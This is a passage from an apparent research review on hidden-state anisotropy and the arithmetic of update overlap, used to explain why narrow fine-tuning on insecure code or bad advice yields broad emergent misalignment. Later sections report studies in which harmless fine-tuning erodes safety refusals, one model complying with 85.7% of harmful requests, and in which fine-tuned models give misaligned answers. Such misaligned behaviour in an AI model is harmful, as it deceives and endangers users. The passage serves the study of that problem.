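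It makes no difference to the geometric explanation whether a positive dot product comes from one coordinate or thousands. The normalization step before each transformer block is a more serious problem, because it rescales the hidden state and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A small weight on a rogue dimension would make the vectors that reach the block much less similar than the raw hidden states, and a large weight would make them more similar. So high cosines between raw hidden states are only indirect evidence about the vectors that determine how an update spreads.

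A single average can also hide clusters. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Xingyu Cai and colleagues reported in 2021 that hidden states can be isotropic, but only within small clusters or low-dimensional surfaces. If coding prompts formed one cluster and cooking prompts another, each cluster would have its own mean. What the coding prompts share could then help an update spread among them without reaching the cooking prompts.

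### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

Many researchers attributed anisotropy to uneven word frequencies. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this by measuring models that read characters or bytes and models that process speech or images. All the character-level and byte-level models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and the speech models had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer, so word frequency can't be the only cause.

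Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer argued the opposite the same year in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, using large Pythia models as their counterexample. Other groups have measured average cosines of 0.6 to 0.8 in Pythia models, so this counterexample probably depends on the model's size and on which vectors one compares. But Godey and colleagues themselves found low average cosines throughout two image transformers, ViT and MiT, so anisotropy is not inherent in the sense that every transformer must have it.

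Models other than transformers can be anisotropic too. ELMo, one of Ethayarajh's three models, is an LSTM, an older design that passes information from word to word without a transformer's attention. Mamba, a more recent alternative, summarizes the text so far in a running state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared Mamba's final states for ten sentences on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. For vectors from the same model averaged over each sentence's tokens, the figure was 0.453. The averaged vectors were much less similar here, unlike in the made-up example above, because the two kinds of vector come from different parts of the model.

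### Measurements of current models

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* measured both the average cosine and the concentration of variance. For each layer of 21 models, it took 5,000 random pairs of hidden states from text in ten languages, and counted how many principal directions account for 98% of the variance after centering. The results for six of the models, each at the layer where its languages overlap most, are:

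| Model | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

Two is the lowest number the method allows. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 dimensions and the same average cosine, but OPT's variance fills most of the space, while Qwen3's almost fits in a plane. OPT resembles the 0.6/0.4 example, with an even larger shared part.

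The few directions that hold nearly all the variance can carry very little information. In the layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM-7.1B where the variance had collapsed into those directions, a simple classifier that used only them couldn't identify a sentence's language better than chance. With only the remaining directions, it was right 96% to 99% of the time. Subtracting the common mean also barely changed which tokens were nearest neighbors. A score from 0 to 1, based on neighbors from other languages, changed by 0.003 on average. The common mean can therefore be large without interfering with how well the model tells texts apart.

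Not every model has high cosines. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* found averages of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model. These averages hardly varied from layer to layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain why they are low. The same paper notes that another group found rising cosines in Llama, but between tokens of the same prompt, which affect one another through attention. Only comparisons across prompts bear on whether the effects of training on code could spread to prompts about cooking. Neither model is among the 21 above, and the difference in cosines may well be real.

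*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found another kind of concentration in a Llama model. Across 4,096 tokens, what each layer adds to the residual stream clusters around 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. But for two different tokens, the contributions of neighboring layers had an average cosine of −0.004, so a layer's contributions can be concentrated in part of the space without adding to a direction that all layers and tokens share.

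Training after pretraining can change these properties in either direction. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the anisotropy of Gemma-3 1B was 0.997 in the base model and 0.982 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Although this drop was small, Gemma's arrangement of emotions relative to one another became more like that of the other models, with correlations rising from about 0.2 to between 0.53 and 0.63. In BLOOM-560M, instruction tuning instead concentrated the variance, reducing the 20 directions in the table to 2.

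#### Input embeddings are much less aligned

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) covers the largest recent models for which anyone has published a comparison, but it measures the input embedding table rather than hidden states. This table holds the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary, before any layer has acted on it. The average cosine was 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3-Base, 0.02 in Qwen3-32B, 0.05 in GPT-OSS-120B, 0.06 in Gemma-3-1B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B. It was high only in SmolLM2-135M, by far the smallest model, at 0.45.

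Gemma-3 1B's embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.06, while its hidden states are almost parallel. The alignment must therefore arise mostly inside the network, as in the older models Ethayarajh studied. A low average cosine similarity between embeddings is not evidence against a large common mean in the layers that fine-tuning changes.

Shravan also reports the length of the mean embedding, which is 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and between 0.19 and 0.35 for every other model except SmolLM2. He concludes that GPT-OSS is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. This seems mistaken, because the length of the mean also depends on how long the embeddings are. If GPT-OSS's embeddings have similar lengths, a mean length of 22 and an average cosine of 0.05 imply that each embedding is about 100 long, so the mean is less than a quarter as long as a typical embedding. SmolLM2's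 mean is shorter, at 2.18, but it is about two thirds as long as a typical embedding in that model.

### Massive activations

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to a single layer in each model they studied. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state is about as large as the others until layer 7. There, the normalization step puts unusual weight on the coordinates where the first token's values are already large, and the feed-forward block greatly amplifies the result. Since later layers only add to the residual stream, the huge vector persists through the middle of the network.

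Its direction is also nearly the same for every input, even though the first token differs from prompt to prompt. Qwen3-4B doesn't place a fixed marker at the start of each text, as some models do. In the layer after the massive activation appears, attention heads begin to give the first token a disproportionate share of their attention, a pattern known as an attention sink.

One coordinate can be both a rogue dimension and the site of a massive activation. Roh and colleagues measured coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B on a biology question. Its average value across layers was 2,048 at the marker that opens the text, 324 at the word "The" and between 130 and 147 at the other tokens that activated it most strongly. The second-ranked coordinate they illustrate never exceeded 65 on the same question.

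Massive activations can make unrelated texts seem far more similar than most of their tokens are. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens. The first token's hidden state has length 300 and points in the same direction in every prompt, while the other 99 have length 1 and are perpendicular to every other hidden state. The average cosine between random tokens from different prompts is 0.0001, because only pairs of first tokens are similar. But if the hidden states in each prompt are averaged before comparison, the first one dominates the average, and the cosine between any two prompts is 0.999.

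Massive activations could also explain why the variance in Qwen3 and SmolLM3 collapses into two directions. Variance depends on squared length, so if one token in 30 had a hidden state 300 times as long as the rest and pointing in a fixed direction, that direction would hold more than 99.9% of the variance. In the Qwen3 models, the collapse spans 19 to 23 consecutive layers, as one would expect if massive activations appeared in one layer and persisted through the middle of the network. Neither paper tested this explanation. It would not account for Qwen3-8B's average cosine of 0.99, because cosine similarity ignores length and most random pairs of tokens don't include a first token.

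Massive activations could spread a fine-tuning update from code to cooking only through the first token, which every later token can attend to. Nief and colleagues' results on subliminal learning suggest this is possible, since much of the effect they found depended on a shared system prompt. This mechanism differs from similarity between the hidden states of code and cooking.

### Proposed causes

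#### Token frequency

If $h$ is the final hidden state and $y$ the correct next token, a gradient step changes the unembedding row of each token $v$ by

$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[v = y] - p_v)\,h$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's row moves toward $h$, and every other row moves away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all its updates push it away from whatever hidden state the model currently has. If hidden states already share a direction, these pushes add up. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) calls this the "common enemies effect". As Godey and colleagues recount, Daniel Biś and colleagues argued in 2021 that it makes all the vectors drift together, and found that subtracting the average left them almost perfectly isotropic.

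Byte-level models are anisotropic even though they have few rare tokens, which is evidence that rare tokens don't fully explain anisotropy. Godey and colleagues also see no clear reason why a drift in the embeddings should continue into deeper layers.

#### The Adam optimizer

The terms in brackets above sum to zero over the vocabulary, because the probabilities sum to 1. Under plain gradient descent, some rows of the unembedding matrix move toward $h$ and others away from it, but the average row doesn't move. Nearly all language models are trained with the Adam optimizer or a variant instead. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. This average is smaller for rare tokens, so their steps grow relative to those of common tokens. The steps no longer cancel, so the average row drifts. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a 2025 paper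 by Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk that identifies these running averages as a major cause of anisotropy in embeddings.

Token frequency and Adam both explain a shared direction in the embedding tables, but a shared direction there needn't produce one in the hidden states. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models, with 4 million to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied the training settings. Larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, and weaker weight decay (less shrinking of the weights during training) lowered it. The effective rank of the final hidden states varied little and barely correlated with the matrix's.

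They also fine-tuned the models on Python code and measured how much worse the models became at predicting general text, which is a direct measure of harm outside the training domain. The damage was largely independent of the unembedding matrix's effective rank before fine-tuning. This result doesn't show whether the common mean of the hidden states would have predicted the damage.

#### Self-attention

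An attention head takes the dot products of one token's query vector with other tokens' key vectors, and softmax turns these dot products into attention weights. The head focuses sharply on a few tokens only when their dot products are much larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues took a transformer block with random weights and added the same vector to all its inputs. As this vector grew, attention became sharper. The block's outputs were also slightly more aligned with one another than its inputs were, however large the added vector was.

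Across training checkpoints of BERT models, the average query and the average key moved toward the same direction in the first layers and toward opposite directions in the last layers. Both changes make the dot products larger in magnitude. Godey and colleagues propose that training favors sharp attention, which produces a common mean as a side effect. The evidence that sharp attention produces the common mean is mostly correlational. Adding small vectors had little effect in the untrained block, and the researchers had no checkpoints to track speech or image models through training.

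#### Training along directions already in use

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, by Raphael Bernas and colleagues, starts from how gradient descent updates a weight matrix. The gradient for the matrix is

$$G = \sum_j \delta_j\, x_j^\top$$

where $x_j$ is the input vector for token $j$ and $\delta_j$ is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. An input direction in which the vectors hardly vary contributes little to this sum once the mean is removed, so training barely changes how the matrix responds to it.

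The paper assumes that similar hidden states lie near a curved surface. When a point moves a small distance $t$ along the surface, it moves about $t$ within the flat tangent plane, but curvature moves it only about $t^2$ out of the plane. For $t = 0.1$, the movement out of the plane is about a tenth of the movement within it, and its contribution to the gradient is smaller by the same factor. The layer learns to rely on the tangent directions, which concentrates future gradients in those directions even more.

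To test this, the researchers took hidden states from the first 30% of training in ten models and found their main directions of variation. They measured the size of the gradient along those directions and along an equal number of perpendicular ones. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the squared gradient per direction was 21.3 times as large along the main directions as along the perpendicular ones early in training, and 2.3 times as large late in training. In most of the other models, the gradient was also larger along the main directions, and the difference usually shrank over time. Fine-tuning happens after pretraining, when the difference may already be fairly small.

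Both the derivation and the test subtract the mean from the hidden states first. The account therefore explains how variance becomes concentrated in a few directions, but not why hidden states have a large common mean.

### How far the first premise holds

In many current models, hidden states of unrelated texts are strongly aligned in the sense that they share a large common mean. Even in Llama and Mistral, the average cosine similarity of about 0.2 is far above chance. If the vectors have similar lengths, that average implies a common mean about 45% as long as a typical hidden state. The other forms of anisotropy are weaker support for the premise that unrelated texts are aligned. Concentrated variance is common, though OPT and XGLM lack it, but it doesn't make dot products positive on average. Rogue dimensions support the premise only if they keep the same sign across texts and are still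 large after normalization. Massive activations occur in too few tokens to support it.

If the size of the common mean determined how broadly fine-tuning changes behavior, Qwen and Gemma models should be more susceptible to emergent misalignment than Llama and Mistral models. Domingues and colleagues found the opposite at the extremes of their benchmark, where the two most susceptible models were a Ministral, made by Mistral, and a Llama, while the newest Qwen and Gemma models barely changed. This is weak evidence, because the newest models in these families may have a different geometry from the ones researchers measured, and nobody has published the average cosine and the misalignment rate for the same set of models.

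## How an update on one prompt changes the answer to another

Hidden states that point in similar directions can cause narrow fine-tuning to change behavior broadly only if training on one prompt also changes what the model computes for another. For a single weight matrix, a short calculation shows when this happens and how large the effect is.

### The overlap in a single layer

Take a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $s = Wa$. For a training example, backpropagation gives the error $d$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$. The gradient for the matrix is $d\,a^\top$, so a step of gradient descent changes the matrix by

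$$\Delta W = -\eta\, d\, a^\top$$

Now run a second example, with input $a'$ and error $d'$, through the changed layer. Its output moves by $-\eta\,(a \cdot a')\,d$, and to first order its loss changes by

$$\Delta \ell' = -\eta\,(a \cdot a')(d \cdot d')$$

This is the update overlap between the two examples, which measures how much a gradient step on one changes the loss on the other, to first order. It is the product of the inputs' similarity and the errors' similarity, so similar inputs alone don't make it large. If the errors are perpendicular, the step doesn't affect the second example's loss, however similar the inputs are. If the inputs are similar but the errors point in opposite directions, the step increases that loss.

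Researchers use this formula to trace a model's behavior back to its training data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls it the "ghost dot-product" and uses it to compare every pair of examples in a batch after a single backward pass. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the overlap for a whole network as a sum of these products over its layers. Text adds a term for each pair of tokens, one from each text, so two texts of 100 tokens contribute 10,000 terms per weight matrix.

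The inputs to the embedding table are the opposite extreme from anisotropic hidden states. Each input is a vector with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else, so the dot product of two inputs is 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise. A training step on a coding example can therefore affect the answer to a cooking question through this table only via tokens that both texts contain. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) reports the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different news texts in a small convolutional classifier. It was 0.035 in the embedding table and 0.075, 0.21 and 0.23 in the layers after it. This is consistent with the inputs to later layers having more in common, although more similar errors could also cause it. Transformers may have quite different values.

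### The unembedding matrix

At the unembedding matrix, the input is the final hidden state $h$ and the error is $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct token $y$ and 0 elsewhere. For a second position with hidden state $h'$ and correct token $y'$, the error factor is

$$(p - e_y)\cdot(p' - e_{y'}) = p \cdot p' - p_{y'} - p'_{y} + \mathbb{1}[y = y']$$

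The factor is about 1 or higher when both positions have the same correct token and the model gave it little probability each time. If the correct tokens differ, the factor is often close to zero, and it is negative if the model gives each token some probability at the other position. The update to this matrix from training on one token therefore mostly helps the model predict the same token elsewhere.

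The effect on individual scores is easier to picture. The score of token $v$ at the second position changes by

$$\Delta z'_v = \eta\,(h \cdot h')\,(\mathbb{1}[v = y] - p_v)$$

Suppose a training step raises a token's score by 0.01 in the context it was trained on. In another context, whose hidden state has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first, the token's score rises by 0.006. The most direct prediction from anisotropy is therefore that training on code produces more code in every context.

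### What the common mean adds

Each hidden state is a sum $h = m + r$, where $m$ is the common mean and $r$ is the rest. The dot products between hidden states of unrelated prompts average $\|m\|^2$, so the common mean gives every pair of prompts a baseline overlap. The same holds for the inputs to any other weight matrix if they also have a common mean after normalization. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) reports such a mean in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Nearly all the inputs to the feed-forward block in layer 27 had a positive cosine with their mean, while their cosines with another important direction had mixed signs. This is only one layer of a small model, but it suggests that the common mean reaches the weight matrices.

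#### Training on one domain

The hidden states of prompts from one domain also share a component that other domains lack. Suppose each hidden state has length 1 and is the sum of three perpendicular parts: the common mean, with squared length 0.6; the domain's mean, with squared length 0.1; and an individual part, with squared length 0.3. The individual parts are perpendicular to one another, and so are the means of different domains. A hidden state's dot product is then 1 with itself, 0.7 with another from the same domain, and 0.6 with one from a different domain.

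Now train on $N$ coding prompts, and suppose they all produce the same error $d$. The updates add up to

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, d\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

The table shows how far the layer's output moves, in units of the change that a single step makes on its own prompt:

| Training prompts | Change on a training prompt | Change on an unrelated prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |
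| 10 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 82% |
| 100 | 70.3 | 60.0 | 85% |
| 6,000 | 4,200.3 | 3,600.0 | 86% |

The ratio rises because each individual part affects only its own prompt, while the common and domain parts accumulate. For a large dataset, the ratio approaches $0.6/0.7$, or about 86%, so an update from only coding data would change the answer to a cooking question nearly as much as the answer to a coding question.

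This ratio depends on the domain mean as well as the average cosine between unrelated prompts. If the common mean had a squared length of only 0.2, as the low cosines in Llama and Mistral suggest, and the domain mean stayed at 0.1, the ratio would still be $0.2/0.3$, or 67%. Squared lengths of 0.6 and 0.3 would give the same ratio. To predict from anisotropy how broadly a model changes, researchers would need to know the size of the common mean relative to the domain mean.

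#### Adding prompts with the opposite error

The assumption that every training prompt produces the same error matters a great deal. Add $N$ prompts from a second domain, with a mean of the same size, and suppose their error is $-d$. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two domain means, and ignoring the individual parts, the total update becomes

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta N\, d\,(m + c_1 - m - c_2)^\top = -\eta N\, d\,(c_1 - c_2)^\top$$

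The common mean cancels, so prompts from the first domain change by $0.1N$, prompts from the second change by $-0.1N$, and unrelated prompts don't change at all. The hidden states are as anisotropic as before, but the layer has learned a rule that distinguishes the two domains. The change in the first domain is now a seventh of what it was, so the layer needs seven times as many prompts from each domain to produce the original effect.

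An incomplete balance is much less effective. With half as many opposing prompts, new prompts from the first domain change by $0.4N$ and unrelated ones by $0.3N$, or 75% as much. With 90% as many opposing prompts, unrelated prompts still change 38% as much as new prompts from the first domain.

In general, the part of the update that works through the common mean is

$$-\eta\,\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)\, m^\top$$

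The common mean's contribution to the change depends on the training data only through the sum of the errors. It therefore spreads the average error to other prompts, while differences between the examples' errors cancel out. The average error, not the common mean, determines the direction of the change, whether toward hostile answers or polite ones.

At the unembedding matrix, the average error for a token is the average probability the model gives it minus how often it occurs. Suppose the word "return" makes up 2% of the tokens in a code dataset and the model gives it an average probability of 2%. Individual training steps push its score up and down, but the pushes that act through the hidden states' common mean cancel out. A model that already predicts code well should therefore not become much more likely to write "return" in general. Tokens that occur more often in the data than the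 model predicts would become more likely on other prompts too.

A bias term, which a layer adds to its output whatever the input, behaves the same way because it acts like a weight whose input is always 1. In Yeh and colleagues' classifier, the sizes of the individual gradients added up to similar totals for the 102 biases (about 627,000) and the roughly 21,000 weights (about 559,000). But the biases moved only 0.74 between checkpoints, compared with 4.37 for the weights, because the examples pushed the biases in opposing directions. News texts from several categories are likely to produce opposing errors, but the gradients from 6,000 examples of the same bad behavior may cancel much less.

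Yeh and colleagues argued that, because of this cancellation, last-layer gradients are a poor guide to which training examples influenced a prediction. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes this. In larger language models, it found little or no correlation between the amount of cancellation in a layer and how accurate models became after retraining on data selected with that layer's gradients. This is an objection to using cancellation to choose a layer, not to the arithmetic by which opposite errors cancel.

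### From one layer to the whole model

A whole network has an equivalent formula. If $f(x)$ is one of the model's outputs, such as a token's score, then a small step on $x$ changes the output on $x'$ by about

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x)}\,K(x', x), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta f(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x)$$

Researchers call $K$ the neural tangent kernel. Each weight matrix contributes one term to it, the dot product of the matrix's inputs on the two prompts times the dot product of the corresponding backpropagated vectors. Anisotropy makes hidden states more similar across prompts, so it enlarges the first factor in each term. The size of the sum also depends on the backpropagated vectors, which the similarity of hidden states doesn't determine.

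*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis by Yi Ren, separates the change in the log-probabilities into three matrices:

$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x', x)\,\mathcal{G}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the error $p - e_y$ on the training example, $\mathcal{K}$ is the kernel for all the output scores at once, and $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts a probability-weighted average from the resulting changes, which removes any part of the update that raises every score equally. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same approach to supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

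Ren illustrates the formula with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. After one step on an image of a 4, the network assigned more probability to "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changed its answer for an image of a 0. The update mainly affected similar images, with no large baseline common to all images, so sharing weights does not automatically produce such a baseline.

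#### How long the formula stays accurate

The kernel describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which the same kernel describes a whole training run. Each step must be small enough for a linear approximation, and the gradients $\nabla_\theta f$ must stay close to what they were before training. In experiments on 14 language tasks, training often came close to meeting both conditions if the researchers phrased the task as filling in a missing word, and a meaningful prompt was crucial. These were classification tasks with small datasets, so long fine-tuning runs for chat models may depart further from the approximation.

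Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, likewise don't assume linear behavior. They add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and bound the difference between the real model and its linear approximation. If the penalty is too strong, the model learns the new task less well. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for ordinary fine-tuning, which is that the kernel changes in size but its directions remain stable, so the initial kernel remains a useful guide later. If so, the initial overlap between prompts could predict where a change spreads, even if not how large it becomes.

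#### LoRA

A LoRA adapter $sBA$ usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so the first step changes only $B$. The dot product $a \cdot a'$ in the overlap then becomes $(Aa) \cdot (Aa')$. A random matrix approximately preserves the angle between two vectors. At rank 32, a cosine of 0.6 typically ends up between about 0.5 and 0.7. The baseline from the common mean therefore carries over to LoRA, at least at the beginning. Later steps also change $A$, which could make the adapter more or less sensitive to the common mean.

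### Normalization and Adam

In most current models, normalization divides a hidden state by its root-mean-square size before it reaches a weight matrix, which removes the effect of its length. Without normalization, a massive activation of length 300 would have a dot product of 90,000 with another like it in a different prompt. With normalization, the pair counts about as much as any other two vectors that point the same way. Massive activations should therefore not dominate the update overlap, even though they can dominate an average over a prompt's hidden states.

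Normalization also limits how much a shift along the common mean can change the output. Lengthening the final hidden state has no effect on the output, so only the part of a shift that changes the hidden state's direction matters. In the 0.6/0.1/0.3 example, removing the component along the hidden state leaves a shift along the common mean with only 40% of its squared length, while a random shift keeps nearly all of it. The common mean helps an update reach every prompt, but shifting the hidden state along that mean is not a very effective way to change the output.

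Adam changes the overlap more fundamentally because it rescales the step for each weight separately. Ding and colleagues estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's performance by retraining on many subsets of the data, first with plain gradient descent and then with Adam. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.06. A calculation based on plain gradients can therefore be badly wrong about which examples influence one another under Adam.

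Early in training, Adam behaves roughly like a method that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for this case, in which one of the two gradients is replaced by its signs. For a single token in a single layer, the output on another input $a'$ then changes by

$$-\eta\;\text{sign}(d)\,\big(\text{sign}(a) \cdot a'\big)$$

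Using only the sign of each gradient entry makes rogue dimensions much less important. In the final layer of XLNet, one rogue dimension has a value of about 180. A step of plain gradient descent on one token would therefore change the output on an unrelated token about 99% as much as on the original. With a sign-based step, the figure is about 28% if the other coordinates are independent and normally distributed, because the rogue dimension contributes 180 to a total of about 650 instead of nearly all of it.

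Now consider the case where the common mean is instead spread evenly over all coordinates, accounts for 0.6 of the squared length, and the rest is normally distributed. The effect on the second prompt, as a share of the effect on the first, then rises from 60% under gradient descent to about 72% when the update uses only the gradient's signs. Two models with equally high cosines can therefore spread updates quite differently under Adam, depending on whether the cosines come from one coordinate or thousands. Real batches are more complicated because Adam combines the gradients of many tokens before rescaling them, so the result no longer separates neatly into an input factor and an error factor.

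### Drift that the first step does not reveal

Even an exact calculation of the first step can miss changes that develop later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study how harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior when its initial gradient hardly overlaps with the directions in weight space on which that behavior depends. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by

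$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

Update overlap measures the first term. The second term arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if $g$ is perpendicular to every sensitive direction, $(\nabla g)\,g$ need not be, so the training path can curve into those directions.

Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition has three requirements: a safety behavior depends strongly on only a few directions, the initial gradient barely overlaps with them, and curvature bends the training path toward them. They prove that under this condition, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. They also assume that the starting model is optimal for the safety behavior, so damage grows with the square of the distance moved in those directions. Early in training, damage is therefore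 proportional to $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, compared with 4 if the initial gradient directly overlapped with the sensitive directions.

Their experiments support only part of this account. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. For each fine-tuned model, they scored how much the weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions, which they had estimated from 100 safe answers. When they trained all the weights, the scores for the bad-advice datasets were similar to those for openly harmful data, and the scores for ordinary datasets were much lower. One exception was a set of 100 harmless-looking examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, the relation between overlap and harmfulness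 was unclear.

The score uses the weight change after fine-tuning, so it shows whether that change lies in sensitive directions, but not how training produced it. The curvature term required too much compute to calculate. The $t^4$ law therefore remains a theoretical result about early training, and the experiments are also compatible with ordinary first-order overlap.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that initial gradients do not fully predict the effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, choosing those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those whose gradients conflicted least, or a random sample. All three choices weakened refusals to a similar degree. In the worst case across their experiments, a model that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied with 85.7% of them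 after fine-tuning.

They attribute the damage to increased curvature near the output. In the last layer, the curvature for one feed-forward matrix grew by a factor of 11.2 on safety prompts and 1.2 on science questions. But the results of their comparison of example sets would also be expected if all harmless examples pushed the model in some shared direction, because selecting among the examples would not remove that shared component. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring it. Both groups tested whether models refuse harmful requests. Models trained on insecure code largely still refuse them, so these results may not carry over to emergent misalignment.

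### Measuring the first step in a 14-billion-parameter model

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured directly whether the first step on narrow data pushes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct toward misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For each test prompt, Nadaf chose one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length, both from models that earlier fine-tuning had made misaligned. Taking both answers from the same source keeps differences in writing style between models from being mistaken for differences in alignment. Nadaf then measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The margin can show changes too small to alter the text the model writes.

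Nadaf took the gradient of the training loss on 64 examples and kept only the signs, which is almost exactly Adam's first step. He then computed the cosine between this step and the direction that raises the margin fastest. A positive value means that, to first order, the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Averaged over 75 groups of related prompts, the results were:

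| First step computed from | Cosine with the misalignment margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with the answers shuffled among prompts | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary chat with aligned answers | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| A random direction | 0.000003 |

A cosine of 0.02 is large for a model with more than ten billion trainable dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular. Every step computed from real text, including secure code, overlaps with the margin thousands of times more than the random direction does.

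These results count against explaining emergent misalignment by the size of this overlap. Training on harmless chat pushes the model toward misaligned answers more than training on insecure code does. Training on insecure code with the answers shuffled across prompts, which keeps the same tokens but breaks their relation to the prompts, pushes it further still. A large overlap with the margin is therefore not specific to bad training data.

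Insecure and educational code differ only in the request, so comparing them isolates the effect of intent. The two steps' effects had a correlation of 0.99 across the 75 groups of prompts, meaning that groups that responded strongly to one also responded strongly to the other. Insecure code had the larger effect in 69% of the groups, by an average of about 7% of their shared baseline. This difference is statistically clear but small, and it is the only part of the first step that could explain why the two datasets have different effects.

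The first step also predicts which prompts will change most later. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on each dataset and measured the margin at six points, up to 375 steps. The correlation between the initial overlap and the later change was already present at step 20 and was between 0.77 and 0.80 throughout. But the first step on one dataset predicted the changes from the other nearly as well, so it mostly predicts how easily a prompt's margin moves under either kind of training. The models' written answers didn't show the expected difference either. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on educational code.

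Nadaf also applied this measure to the total weight changes of three broadly misaligned models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Their cosines with the margin were only 0.0028 to 0.0037, five to seven times smaller than that of the first step on insecure code. The training data differed, so this doesn't cleanly compare the start and end of one run. Still, a model can evidently become misaligned without following the direction that raises the margin fastest at the start. In other experiments, Nadaf traced the misalignment to a small set of directions that represent character.

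The large shared baseline resembles what a common mean would produce, but Nadaf doesn't establish what it consists of. A common mean would make the input factors positive for unrelated texts, but it would not explain why the error factors also line up so that chat, code and shuffled answers all favor the misaligned answer. The texts also share chat formatting, and any fine-tuning might weaken habits from the model's earlier training. Nadaf considers whether training on almost any text makes the aligned answers less likely, but in the one case where he measured the two answers separately, the aligned answers became more likely. A more direct test of anisotropy would subtract each layer's mean input when computing the first step and measure how much of the 0.02 remains.

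## Whether fine-tuning learns a change everywhere or a rule for one domain

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give it in two ways. It could learn a constant shift, which changes its hidden states in nearly the same way whatever the prompt. Or it could learn a conditional rule, which changes them only when the prompt is about medicine. If $b$ is the direction of the change, fine-tuning adds one of these to the hidden state for prompt $x$:

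$$\text{constant shift: } b \qquad\qquad \text{conditional rule: } g(x)\,b$$

Here $g(x)$ is about 1 for medical prompts and about 0 for all others. If every training prompt is medical, $g(x)$ is about 1 throughout the dataset, so the constant shift and the medical-only rule have essentially the same training loss. Which one the model learns then depends on which gradient descent reaches more easily. The common mean gives each update a baseline effect on every prompt, which might make the constant shift easier to reach.

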